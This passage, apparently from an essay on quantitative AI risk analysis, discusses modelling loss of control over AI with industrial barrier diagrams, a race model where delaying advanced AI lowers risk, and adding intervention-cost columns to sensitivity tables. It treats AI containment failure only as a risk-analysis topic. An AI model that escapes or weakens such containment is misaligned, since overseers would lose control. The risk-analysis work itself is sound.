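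Some modellers already test interventions directly. One quantitative study models loss of control over AI with barrier diagrams from industrial safety, and measures how the results change when groups of safety barriers become less likely to fail. In the economist's race model, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to solve alignment. Those dates were assumptions chosen for comparison, but the calculation gives policymakers an estimate of how delay affects risk, which a share of variance or pinball loss can't provide.

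Research can still lead to intervention. Learning that containment is likely to fail could persuade a government to pay for a precaution it would otherwise have skipped, even though the knowledge alone doesn't make containment safer. An analyst can show the effects of both research and intervention by adding a column to the table of shares. For each input, the column would give how far the largest realistically achievable reduction would lower the mean and the 95% quantile of Y, and what that reduction would cost.
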